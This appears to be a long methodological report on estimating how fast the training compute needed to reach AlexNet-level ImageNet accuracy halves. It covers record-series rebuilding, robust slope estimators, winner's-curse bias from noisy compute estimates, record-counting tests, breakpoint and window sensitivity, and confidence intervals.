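That model is VGG-11, a network from the University of Oxford whose preprint appeared on 4 September 2014. It needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the target, but without AlexNet it becomes the first record. GoogLeNet follows 13 days later with a sixth of that compute. The line becomes much steeper, so the halving time falls to 11.9 months, whereas removing AlexNet without rebuilding the series wrongly raised it to 17.1.

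Leave-one-out therefore has to rebuild the record series after each removal:

| Model removed | Models that become records | Halving time after rebuilding (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | VGG-11 (September 2014) | 11.9 |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 (December 2015), SqueezeNet v1.1 (February 2016) | 13.7 |
| MobileNet v1 | none | 15.1 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | MobileNet v2 (January 2018) | 15.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | none | 15.0 |
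| EfficientNet-b0 | none | 15.3 |
| Any of the ten non-records | none | 15.3 |

A model that replaces a removed record always needed more compute than some earlier or simultaneous model, or it would already have been a record. Its effect on the slope depends on where it enters the line. VGG-11 raises the early end, which makes the decline look faster, while MobileNet v2 raises the later part and makes the decline look slightly slower.

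The 11.9-month figure is not a serious alternative estimate. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) set out to raise accuracy by making networks deeper, so VGG-11 is a poor guide to the least compute needed in 2014. Its place in the series also depends on those 13 days. VGG and GoogLeNet both grew out of entries to the 2014 ImageNet contest. If both were dated to the contest, as AlexNet is, GoogLeNet's lower value would set the running minimum, VGG-11 would drop out again, and the halving time would return to about 17 months. Without AlexNet, the estimate is therefore 12 or 17 months, depending on the dating convention. The 15.3-month estimate depends on AlexNet's compute value being about right.

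### Medians of pairwise slopes

The Theil–Sen estimator, another way to fit a line, limits the effect of a bad point by taking the median of the slopes between every pair of points. For the AlexNet records, the 15 pairwise rates run from 0.24 halvings per year (ShuffleNet v1 to ShuffleNet v2) to 4.25 (MobileNet v1 to ShuffleNet v1). The median is 0.81, from GoogLeNet to ShuffleNet v1, which gives a halving time of 14.9 months.

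A related method, the repeated median, takes the median slope through each point, then the median of those six values. It gives 14.7 months. Both results are close to the least-squares estimate, so no single record's compute value is moving that estimate far from what most pairs of records give.

The median does help if one compute value is badly wrong. If AlexNet's compute were ten times higher, least squares would give a halving time of 10 months and Theil–Sen 12.7 months, and raising AlexNet's compute further would not change the Theil–Sen result. With six records, Theil–Sen can withstand one arbitrary error but not two, because one bad point affects only five of the 15 slopes, while two affect nine, which is a majority. The repeated median can withstand two arbitrary errors.

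Neither method protects against a change in the list of records. When VGG-11 replaces AlexNet, the five pairs that contain VGG-11 all have steep slopes, and the Theil–Sen halving time drops from 14.9 months to 12.7. A median also does little to correct an error shared by most of the models, such as one caused by a learning-rate schedule that suits all the later networks better than it suits AlexNet.

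The median also ignores useful information about how far apart in time the models in each pair are. MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1 appeared 11 weeks apart, so their pairwise halving time of 2.8 months is weak evidence of a seven-year trend. Theil–Sen gives that pair the same weight as AlexNet and EfficientNet, while least squares gives it almost none. Weighting the pairs by the time between them fixes this, but it also restores much of the influence of AlexNet that the median was meant to limit.

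Adding early data would help more than changing the estimator. One additional record-setting model from autumn 2013 would cut AlexNet's leverage from 0.67 to 0.46.

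## Why a running minimum of noisy estimates is biased

The record rule selects models with low compute estimates, so it favours underestimates as well as efficient models. The worked numbers below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

### The lowest of several estimates

Write the base-2 logarithm of a model's estimated compute as

yᵢ = xᵢ + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the true value and eᵢ the error, both in halvings. A negative error is favourable, because it makes the model look more efficient than it is. Suppose the errors average zero across all models. A model picked at random then has an expected error of zero, but the model with the lowest estimate does not. If two models truly needed the same compute, the one with the lower error comes out ahead, and its error is negative three times out of four.

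Economists call this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the field is worth, even if the companies' estimates are right on average.

The bias grows with the number of models. The table gives the expected value of the lowest of k independent, normally distributed errors, first in standard deviations and then as the factor by which the lowest estimate understates the true compute. Averages are on the logarithmic scale.

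| Number of equal models (k) | Expected lowest error (standard deviations) | Shortfall with a noise factor of 2 | Shortfall with a noise factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 2 | −0.56 | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 5 | −1.16 | 2.2× | 3.6× |
| 10 | −1.54 | 2.9× | 5.4× |
| 16 | −1.77 | 3.4× | 7.0× |

The last row describes a field in which nothing improves. Sixteen equally efficient models appear one after another, and the typical error in their compute estimates is a factor of three. The first model's estimate is right on average, but by the sixteenth the running minimum has fallen about sevenfold, or 2.8 halvings. Over seven years, that looks like one halving every 30 months. More than half of the fall comes with the first five models, so the spurious progress slows over time.

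Sports records can also improve by chance. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes a study in which Gembris and colleagues asked how much the best track and field results would improve by chance if ability never changed. In 50–80% of the events, they could not rule out constant ability.

Real models also differ in their true efficiency, which changes the calculation. Suppose the true values for sixteen models vary by a typical factor of 3, and the estimates add a noise factor of 3. On average, the lowest estimate is 4.0 halvings below the average model. Half of that gap is error, so the model with the lowest estimate needed about 3.9 times its estimated compute. The most efficient of the sixteen, which may be a different model, needed only about 2.2 times the lowest estimate. The running minimum therefore underestimates the compute needed by the apparent record holder more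 than it underestimates the least compute any model needed.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's stated ranges imply noise factors. If the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in either direction, so a range of a factor of 3 in either direction implies a noise factor of about 2.

| Epoch AI's label | 90% range, either way | Implied noise factor | Average fall across sixteen equal models |
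|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 2.0 | 3.3-fold |
| Likely | 10× | 4.1 | 12-fold |
| Speculative | 31× | 8.1 | 40-fold |

If sixteen equally efficient models had only "speculative" compute estimates, the running minimum would fall on average by almost as much as the 44-fold reduction reported for AlexNet. The estimates in the AlexNet series are much more reliable than that, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations the same way for every model and took the number of epochs from actual training runs.

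When a dataset mixes good and bad estimates, the bad ones tend to set the records. Suppose sixteen models used the same amount of training compute, and eight have "confident" estimates while eight have "speculative" ones. The lowest estimate will be a speculative one about 95% of the time. Adding poorly documented models to a dataset can therefore make the fitted line less accurate.

Outright mistakes in the compute figures distort the estimate most. Aaron Scher fitted record lines to language models released between 2023 and 2025. Early versions of his analysis used Epoch AI's compute figures without correction and gave reductions as large as 200-fold a year. He traced this to a couple of models with wrong compute figures in the database, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. After he checked the models that most affected the lines and corrected some of their figures, his weighted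 average was about 60-fold a year and his median 16-fold. Going from 200-fold to 60-fold a year lengthens the halving time from 1.6 months to 2.0.

Scher also noted that a compute estimate that is far too low sets a record, while one that is far too high is usually left out without anyone noticing, unless it belongs to the first model to reach the target.

MobileNet v2 needed 20.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match AlexNet and set no record, so an estimate three times too high would not have changed the halving time. But omitting the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes would have lowered the estimate to 6.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That error would have made MobileNet v2 a record in January 2018, removed ShuffleNet v2 from the series, and shortened the halving time from 15.3 months to 14.2.

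A false record can also hide real ones. If compute halves every year and one record-holder's estimate is ten times too low, accurately measured models need more than three years of progress to beat it.

### Bias in level and bias in slope

A running minimum that is too low by the same factor at every date is biased in level but still gives the right halving time, because the trend line shifts down without changing slope. The halving time is wrong only if the bias changes over the period, which biases the slope.

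When progress is steady, the bias in level stops growing. Suppose the compute needed for a target halves every year, a new model appears every six months, and the noise factor is 3. A three-year-old model still has a lower estimate than the newest one only if its error is more favourable by at least three halvings, a factor of eight. Older models therefore gradually stop mattering, and the running minimum is in effect the lowest of the last few estimates. On average, it is 0.67 halvings below the true requirement with two models and 1.06 below with five, then levels off at about 1.10 below, a factor of 2.1.

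*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) studies this kind of series, in which each value is a steady trend plus an independent random term. Without a trend, the chance that the nth value sets a record is 1/n, so records become rarer. With a trend in the direction of the records, the chance approaches a constant above zero, provided the random term has a finite average. In the example with one halving a year, about 38% of new models set records in the long run.

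The formula is simple when the random term follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often arises in the study of extremes. If c is the trend per model, measured in units of the distribution's scale, the chance that the nth model sets a record is

pₙ = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

With the example's trend and standard deviation, c is about 0.40. Sixteen models would then produce 6.6 records on average, compared with 3.4 without a trend.

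Franke and colleagues find that a trend generally has less effect on records when the random term, here the estimation error, has a broader distribution. If the tails are so heavy that the average is infinite, the trend eventually makes no difference to how often records occur. Errors in compute estimates are not that extreme, but an occasional hundredfold mistake in a database has a similar effect to a lesser degree.

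#### The first model

The first model enters the series automatically, so its expected error is zero, but later records tend to have errors that make their compute look too low. The running minimum therefore drops too far early on, which makes the fitted line too steep.

In the example with one halving a year, comparing the first model with the running minimum seven years later gives 8.1 halvings on average instead of 7, and a halving time of 10.4 months instead of 12. After only two years, the same comparison gives 3.1 halvings instead of 2, and a halving time of 7.8 months. The extra drop is about 1.1 halvings in both cases, so it distorts the estimated halving time more when the series is shorter.

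A regression has the same problem, because the first model usually has the highest leverage. In the AlexNet series, each factor of 2 by which the estimates for the five later records are too low, on average, adds 0.126 halvings per year to the fitted rate. If those estimates were 20% too low on average and AlexNet's was right, the true halving time would be 16.1 months instead of 15.3. If they were too low by a factor of 2, it would be 18.2 months.

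#### A growing number of models

The more models an analyst has to choose from, the lower the lowest estimate is likely to be. Wergen cites a 1975 model by Yang, who wanted to explain why athletes kept breaking records as more people took part in sport. Yang showed that if the number of competitors grows exponentially, the chance of a new record settles at a constant, even though nobody's underlying ability improves.

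Suppose one model appears in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and so on, all equally efficient and all with a noise factor of 3. By the end of the sixth year there are 63 models, and the running minimum of their estimated training compute has fallen 13-fold on average. Between the end of the third year and the end of the sixth, it halves 1.6 times, or once every 23 months. This spurious decline is fairly steady, so it looks like an exponential trend. With sixteen models arriving at a constant pace, the decline slows down, which might reveal that it is spurious.

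This matters for recent language models because far more of them appear each year than a decade ago. Real progress reduces the bias, since older models are no longer candidates for the minimum, but a growing number of new models still pushes the minimum further below the true line.

#### Changing noise

The bias is proportional to the size of the errors, so it changes if estimates get better or worse. Suppose there are ten models a year and the noise factor rises from 2 to 4 over five years because developers disclose less. The lowest of each year's ten estimates is then too low by 1.5 halvings at the start and 3.1 at the end. A true rate of one halving a year appears to be 1.31, and the halving time appears to be 9.2 months instead of 12. If disclosure improves and the noise factor falls from 4 to 2, the halving time appears to be 17 months.

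Wergen reports work by Krug on series whose spread increases while their average stays the same. The increasing spread alone produces extra records, unless the distribution has very heavy tails. A run of new records can therefore come from better models, more models or worse estimates.

### Models missing from the dataset

The running minimum can also be too high, because a dataset may leave out the most efficient models. The published series almost certainly leave some out, and OpenAI believed its own list did.

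Economists who compare the efficiency of firms have studied both directions of error. They estimate the smallest input that can produce a given output. One of their simplest estimators, the free disposal hull, takes the lowest input among the observed firms that produce at least that much. The running minimum is the same estimator, with training compute as the input and the target score as the output, if we also assume that methods available at one date remain available later.

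If every input value is exact, the free disposal hull can never fall below the true minimum. It usually lies above the minimum because the sample rarely contains the most efficient firm possible, and it gets closer as the sample grows. If the inputs contain errors, the hull can fall below the true minimum, and a single value that is far too low can pull the whole estimate down.

Suppose twenty models reached a target in some period, and their true compute varies by a typical factor of 3. If the dataset has exact values for a random five of them, the lowest value is about 2.2 times the true minimum of the twenty. If those five values are instead estimates with a noise factor of 3, the lowest falls to about 1.3 times the true minimum, because the downward bias from noise partly cancels the upward bias from the missing models. With noisy estimates for all twenty, only the noise bias remains,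 and the lowest estimate is below the true minimum by a factor of 2.3.

Incomplete coverage also affects the slope only if the coverage changes over time. If compute values were exact, the true halving time were 12 months, and coverage improved from five models in twenty to all twenty over five years, the measured halving time would be 9.8 months. If coverage worsened by the same amount, the measured halving time would be 15.5 months.

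A missing model at the start of a series causes particular trouble because the first remaining record then sets how high the line starts. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached the capability level of xAI's Grok 3 before Grok 3 did but had no good compute estimate, so Grok 3 became the first model in the series for that level. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, as Scher thinks plausible, the true decline was less steep than the one he measured.

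The order-m frontier, a second estimator from the efficiency literature, uses the expected minimum among m randomly drawn firms, with m fixed in advance, instead of the single lowest value. One bad estimate affects only the draws that contain it, and a larger dataset does not automatically produce a lower frontier.

The AlexNet data allow a rough check of this kind. Nine models date from 2014–2016 and six from 2017–2019. The lowest compute value falls from 61.4 to 6.0 (× 10¹⁵ FLOP) between the two periods, a factor of 10. Averaging the minimum over every possible group of three models in each period gives 77 and 8.4, a factor of 9, so one lucky estimate among the later models cannot account for the decline. However, an order-m frontier describes what a fairly good model needed, rather than the least compute that would suffice. Estimating that minimum requires either accepting the noisier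 estimate or modeling all the data together.

### Counting the records

A series can be tested for a trend by counting its records, even when the size of the errors is unknown. F. G. Foster and A. Stuart proposed such a test in *Distribution-Free Tests in Time-Series Based on the Breaking of Records* (1954). It uses only the order of the values, so neither their units nor the shape of their distribution matters.

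If there is no trend and every ordering of the models is equally likely, the nth model has a 1/n chance of setting a record, regardless of which other models set one. We can therefore calculate the exact probability of any number of records. The AlexNet series has six records, compared with an expected 3.4. Without a trend, six or more would occur 6% of the time.

Foster and Stuart counted both record highs and record lows, but counting the highs adds little in the AlexNet data. After AlexNet itself, there are five new lows and one new high, VGG-11. Lows would outnumber highs by four or more about 5% of the time by chance. According to *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records* (2021), the difference between the two counts is suited to testing for a trend in the level of a series, while their sum is suited to testing for a trend in its spread.

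The number of records is only weak evidence of progress, because a model that beat the previous record by 16% (ShuffleNet v2) counts the same as one that beat it by 77% (GoogLeNet).

The size of the falls is stronger evidence than their number, provided the errors are not too large. If sixteen equal models had a noise factor of 2, the running minimum would end at least 44-fold below the first model's estimate in fewer than one in a thousand series. With a noise factor of 3, this would happen in about 7% of series, so the size of the falls would be no more convincing than their number.

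All sixteen values together give much stronger evidence, without any assumption about the noise. The six models published from 2017 onwards are also the six with the lowest compute. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because 2017 was chosen as the dividing point after looking at the data, but allowing for all fifteen possible dividing points still leaves a chance of about 0.2%.

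These probabilities all assume independent draws, but the models aren't independent. The sixteen models include three ResNets, three ShuffleNets and two MobileNets, and most of the later designs borrow from earlier ones. When a team modifies a recent network, the new compute value tends to be close to the old one.

The extreme case is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) notes that in a random walk, a record has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. A walk with sixteen values, no overall trend and no measurement error has 4.5 records on average, and six or more about 33% of the time. The AlexNet models are not a random walk either, but if consecutive models resemble each other, the 6% figure could be far too low.

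A trend breaks independence in a second way. Franke and colleagues found in simulations that, with several common distributions, a record under a trend makes another immediately afterwards less likely than usual. The exception is the Gumbel distribution, whose records remain independent. This dependence doesn't affect the test, which assumes no trend, but it means that analysts can't treat the gaps between records as independent evidence about the rate of progress.

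### Requiring a margin

One possible way to filter out false records is to accept a new record only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013), in *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, simulated thousands of random walks of a million steps each and added random noise whenever they checked whether a position was a record. The noise created false records, and more noise created more of them. Requiring a margin reduced the number of records. For exponentially distributed steps, a margin equal to the average step cuts the long-run number of records to 37% of what it would be without a margin.

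For the AlexNet series, requiring a margin of a factor of 1.5 removes only ShuffleNet v2 and changes the halving time to 15.0 months. With a factor of 2, the list depends on which earlier model a new one has to beat. Edery and colleagues compare each value with the best earlier one, whether or not that counted as a record, which leaves only AlexNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet v1. Comparing each model with the last accepted record would also keep ShuffleNet v2. Both lists give a halving time of about 16 months, so the AlexNet result does not depend on the records set by small margins.

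Requiring a new record to beat the old one by a margin, such as a factor of 2, does not remove the selection bias and can make it worse in the records that remain. If several models are equally efficient, one of them can set an ordinary record if its compute is moderately underestimated, but beating the record by a factor of 2 takes a much larger underestimate. There will be fewer false records, but each will be further from the truth. A fresh estimate of the record-holder's compute, for example from a repeated training run, is a better check because the new estimate wasn't selected for being low.

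## One exponential, a broken line or a series of steps

Every fit so far is based on the assumption that compute falls at one constant rate. The decline could instead change speed partway through, or come in sudden drops with no progress between them. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

| Shape | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | y = a + bt | 3 |
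| Broken line | y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ) | 5 |
| Staircase with m steps | y = L₀ before the first step, L₁ after it, and so on | 2m + 2 |

As before, y is the base-2 logarithm of training compute and t is the date. The broken line has slope b up to the breakpoint τ and slope b + d after it. The staircase needs m + 1 levels and the dates of the m steps between them. Each parameter count includes the error variance, which the analyst must also estimate.

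### The AlexNet records under each shape

The AlexNet records don't look smooth. After GoogLeNet in September 2014, no model set a record for 31 months, although seven of the tested models appeared in that time. Then MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1 set two records within three months. According to the fitted line, about 39 × 10¹⁵ FLOP should have been enough by the end of 2015, but the best of the seven, SqueezeNet, needed 73 × 10¹⁵.

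The gap is only weak evidence of a real pause. If the five records after AlexNet were placed at random among the fifteen later models, 11% of the possible orders would include a run of at least seven models without a record. Three of the seven models in the gap are ResNets from the same preprint, so the seven were not all separate attempts. The shrunken ResNet-50 that Hernandez and Brown trained also needed slightly less compute than GoogLeNet, so the pause depends partly on which sizes of network people chose to publish.

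The straight line leaves a sum of squared gaps of 0.47. The best broken line reduces this by a third, to 0.32. Its break falls between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, not in 2017, where the eye would put it. Every date in those two years fits equally well, because the later segment is the line fitted to the last five records and the earlier one only has to connect AlexNet to it. The two extra parameters therefore only accommodate AlexNet. Before the break, compute halves every 11.5 months if the break is at GoogLeNet and every 5.8 months if it is six months after AlexNet. After the break, it halves every 17.1 months in both cases.

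Staircases with fewer than four steps fit worse than the straight line. The sum of squared gaps is 4.3 for the best one-step staircase, 1.6 for the best with two steps and 0.67 for the best with three. A four-step staircase beats the line, but it uses five levels and four dates to describe six records. A five-step staircase has one level for each record, so it only restates the data.

### Why smooth progress produces steps

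A running minimum is a staircase by construction, even if the least compute needed for the target falls a little every day.

Noise makes the steps longer and taller. In the earlier example, with one halving a year and a new model every six months, about 38% of new models set records in the long run. A record therefore comes every 16 months on average, with an average drop of 1.3 halvings, or a factor of 2.5. Some gaps are much longer, and if records were independent, about one in eleven would last more than 30 months. The chart would appear to show stagnation and breakthroughs even though the underlying progress was steady.

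A step can also come later than the idea behind it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, appeared in 2015. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding that it cut the compute needed to match the accuracy of Inception, another image classifier, by a factor of 14. They credit it with a meaningful part of the AlexNet gains, and they could not get a ShuffleNet to learn without it. ShuffleNet did not appear until 2017, so batch normalisation was available for most of the 31-month gap, before designers combined it with a network small enough to set a record.

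The line through the records uses only the dates on which the minimum fell, so a long flat stretch affects the slope only through the date of the next record. Most of the evidence about whether progress paused comes from the models that failed to set a record, which the line leaves out.

### The price of a breakpoint

A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so a fair comparison has to charge for the extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this, and it has a corrected version for small samples:

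AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared gaps and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance. The preferred shape is the one with the lowest total. The last term, the correction, is negligible when n is much larger than k but dominates when the two are close.

With six records (n = 6), a straight line has k = 3 parameters and an AICc penalty of 18, made up of 2k = 6 and a small-sample correction of 12. A broken line has k = 5, so the correction's denominator, n − k − 1, is zero and AICc is undefined. Six records are therefore too few to compare the two fits with AICc, even if the bend looks sharp.

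If the break date were known in advance, k would be 4 and the penalty 48. To offset the extra 30 points, the break would have to shrink the sum of squared gaps by a factor of about 150. A two-step staircase has k = 6, which makes the correction's denominator −1 and the total penalty −72. Applying the formula anyway would rank this staircase first, because a negative penalty improves its score.

A few more records make the comparison possible, though the broken line still has to fit far better than the straight one:

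| Records | Charge for a straight line | Charge for a broken line | Share of squared error the break must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | undefined | no comparison |
| 7 | 14 | 70 | 99.97% |
| 8 | 12 | 40 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 78% |
| 15 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 43% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 29% |

Even these figures are biased toward the broken line, because they count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter. An ordinary parameter, such as a slope, has one best value, and noise can slightly raise or lower the data's support for it. A breakpoint search tries every possible date and keeps the one where the noise looks most like a bend. If there is no real bend, the breakpoint has no true value to estimate, and the usual theory behind the criterion does not apply.

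In a large-sample test for a shift in one coefficient, the 5% threshold for the test statistic is 3.8 if the analyst fixes the break date beforehand, but about 8.7 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the sample for the best date. An analyst who searches for the date but uses the 3.8 threshold will find far too many breaks.

Without the correction, the AIC penalty is only 4 points larger for the broken line than for the straight one. The straight line still has the better AIC for the AlexNet records, by 1.6 points.

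### False alarms in a much larger dataset

Ho and colleagues tested a breakpoint detector under better conditions. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then looked for accelerations among frontier models, those that were the most capable when released. Their detector fits a line with one break, estimates the date of the break, and flags an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one.

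They first tested the detector on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. With moderate noise and a twofold acceleration affecting all models, the detector detected the acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

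The detector also raised many false alarms. In data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. At the average rate, even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6. An acceleration thought 20% likely beforehand would then be at most 40% likely after an alarm. Ho and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation.

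On the real data, the analysis put a break in April 2024, with capability rising 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a 1.95-fold acceleration that falls just short of the twofold threshold. Adding sparser data from before 2023 reduced the acceleration to about 1.7-fold and moved the break to mid-2024. Ho and colleagues note that growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, a separate measure, also seemed to speed up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75. This gives some support for an acceleration, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

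The obvious explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the estimated break came several months before reasoning models took off. Either the date is imprecise, as estimated breakpoints normally are, or something else had already sped up progress.

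These results concern the highest capability reached at each date, not how fast the compute needed for a fixed target falls. But a running maximum has the same kind of steps as a running minimum, and this detector had far more data than a breakpoint search on six or ten records would have.

### Moving the window

The choice of start and end dates can make progress appear to change speed even when the formula has no breakpoint. The last four AlexNet records, starting with MobileNet v1 in April 2017, give a halving time of 15.5 months. Starting eleven weeks later, with ShuffleNet v1 in July, gives 21.3 months, which makes progress look markedly slower.

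*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same sensitivity in a much larger dataset. It tracks the price of using AI models at constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026. It covers prices rather than training compute, but it also fits a rate to a short, uneven decline. Its price index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or one halving every 16 months. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall, and the index did not fall in the last seven months. Starting one month later lowers the rate to 0.43, or one halving every 19 months.

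The estimated trend in the price of a completed task, which also reflects how many tokens a model uses, depends even more on the window. Zhu fits a regression to a rolling window of several months and links the results. With a 7-month window, the log price rises by 0.79 a year, so the price more than doubles. With a 13-month window, the log price falls by 0.48 a year, a 38% drop in price. The 13-month window produces no result for the first twelve months of data, so its series starts in March 2026, while the 7-month series starts in September 2025.

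The choice of window reversed the main comparison in the first version of the paper. With the 7-month window, the price per task rose while the price per token fell, but with the 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Zhu relied on the 7-month result because the longer window left only five monthly changes. The revised version withdraws the per-task claim because every interval for the trend includes zero.

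The revision also removed a false step at the end of the main series. The first version ran to August 2026 and reported an annual fall of 0.73, or one halving every 11 months. But the August prices came from a different source, and the median change among the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. A series of record-setting models is open to the same error. If an analyst counts operations for the early models and estimates compute for later ones from hardware and training time, a jump at the change of method may have nothing to do with algorithms.

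### A real break in compute growth

Some breaks are large enough to detect despite these problems. *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 survey of training runs, reported that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, or roughly tenfold each year. This is growth in the compute developers chose to use, rather than a fall in the compute a fixed target requires, but it raises the same question of whether the trend is one exponential, a broken line or a series of steps.

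The survey's data began in 2012, so it could not show whether this growth was new. An addendum in 2019 extended the data back to 1959 and found two eras. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. At the old pace, compute would have grown only about sixfold in the five years when it grew 300,000-fold.

The older estimates are less reliable. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of 2 or 3 for models after 2012, but only within a factor of 10 for earlier ones. Even a tenfold error could not account for a break of this size, because it amounts to only 3.3 doublings, compared with about 26 between 1959 and 2012 and 18 in the next five years.

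Changes in hardware use also supported a break at 2012, independently of the chart. Before then, few researchers used graphics processors for machine learning. Once more of them did, they could train on more and more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI divided the years after 2012 into three further periods by how many chips researchers could use together: 1–8 at first, then 10–100, and more than that from 2016. So the same years could be described as one exponential or as a series of steps in engineering practice.

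Knowing the causes of a trend also helps to show how long it can last. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's total hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a tenfold annual rise in compute would require spending to grow about sevenfold a year. Starting from 5 million dollars, a single training run would cost the whole trillion after about six years. The trend therefore had to slow by around 2024, although its shape up to 2018 gave no sign of this. OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away and the trend could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long.

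### Jumps between algorithms

Outside machine learning, progress sometimes does happen in steps. The running time of an exact algorithm, one guaranteed to find the correct answer, is derived mathematically, so there is no noisy estimate to create false steps. The best known running time stays the same until someone publishes a better algorithm.

An algorithm family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* counts 25 in the sorting family, including bubble sort and merge sort. To sort n items, bubble sort needs on the order of n² operations, and merge sort on the order of n log n. For a million items, switching from bubble sort to merge sort cuts the work by a factor of about 50,000 in one step.

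*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) studied 113 such families. Around half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. These figures describe total gains rather than their timing. But a family with few algorithms can improve only a few times, so if its total gain is large, it must have come in large steps.

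Sherry and Thompson also found that improvements had become steadily less common since the 1970s. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) investigated whether this was because many algorithms were already optimal. Liu compared the best known algorithm for each problem with the proven minimum for any algorithm, and found that a few problems still had large gaps. Where there is no gap, no further step of this kind is possible. Training a neural network to a target accuracy has no comparable proven minimum, so nobody can calculate how many steps remain.

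Other evidence points to smoother progress. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 review by Katja Grace of fields including chess, Go and physics simulation, which found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. They also describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute some of this regularity to averaging, because a jump on one problem barely changes the total. A series of records for one target has no such averaging, so it should look more like a staircase than progress across a whole field does, even if the same discoveries drive both.

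### Extrapolating each shape

The shapes differ more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the data. The table extends the AlexNet series beyond EfficientNet (May 2019). The staircase forecast assumes that steps arrive at random, at the past average rate of five in 6.7 years, and that each cuts compute by the past average factor of 2.1.

| Shape | Compute needed after one year (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Compute needed after five years (10¹⁵ FLOP) |
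|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Best-fitting broken line | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| Random steps | 6.0 if no step occurs (47% chance) | between 0.03 and 2.8 (94% chance) |

After five years, the forecasts from the broken line and the constant exponential agree to within a factor of 1.5. The staircase has a similar average rate, but its forecast covers a hundredfold range because the number of steps could easily be as few as one or as many as seven. Nearly half the time, it shows no progress in the first year. So it would be hard to tell from a year without a record whether the trend had ended, or from two records in a few months whether it had accelerated.

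A broken line can give a very different forecast from a single exponential if the break is recent, because the forecast extends only the later segment, which usually has the fewest records. If an analyst adds a break in response to two surprising models, the forecast is in effect based on those two models.

The case for a break is stronger when its date comes from outside the series. The date should match an event likely to affect most later models, such as the arrival of a new kind of hardware or a change in what developers were trying to achieve. The analyst should choose the date before seeing which one fits best, and check that the method of estimating compute did not change at the same time. A similar break in a series built from different models would also strengthen the case.

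The AlexNet series has one plausible breakpoint, April 2017, when MobileNet v1 became the first of several record-setting networks designed for phones, where computation is scarce. With a break fixed at that date, the halving time is 14.9 months before and 16.5 months after. The decline therefore becomes slightly slower, whereas it would be faster if designing for phones had sped up progress.

The change in slope is 0.08 halvings per year, with a standard error of 0.29. To be significant at the 5% level, it would have to be about 0.93, which is more than the entire rate of 0.79, so the decline could have doubled in speed without the change being significant. A complete halt would not have appeared in the fit, because there would have been no new records to include.

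## What interval a handful of records supports

The six AlexNet records can give a range for the halving time that is a few months wide or one that has no upper limit, depending on what the analyst assumes about how the errors arise. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

### The textbook interval

The standard error of a fitted slope depends on how far the points scatter around the line and how widely their dates are spread:

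s = √(RSS / (n − 2))

SE = s / √Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

RSS, the sum of squared gaps between the records and the fitted line, is 0.47 for the AlexNet records. A line has two parameters, so fitting one to six points leaves four degrees of freedom, and s = √(0.47/4) = 0.34 halvings. A typical record therefore lies a factor of 1.27 from the line. The records' squared distances from their average date add up to 31.4, so the slope has a standard error of 0.061 halvings per year.

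With plenty of data, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, because the scatter is itself poorly known. A typical error of anything from a factor of 1.15 to a factor of 2 would be compatible with the scatter of these six points. The interval is

0.787 ± 2.78 × 0.061 = 0.62 to 0.96 halvings per year

or one halving every 12.5 to 19.5 months.

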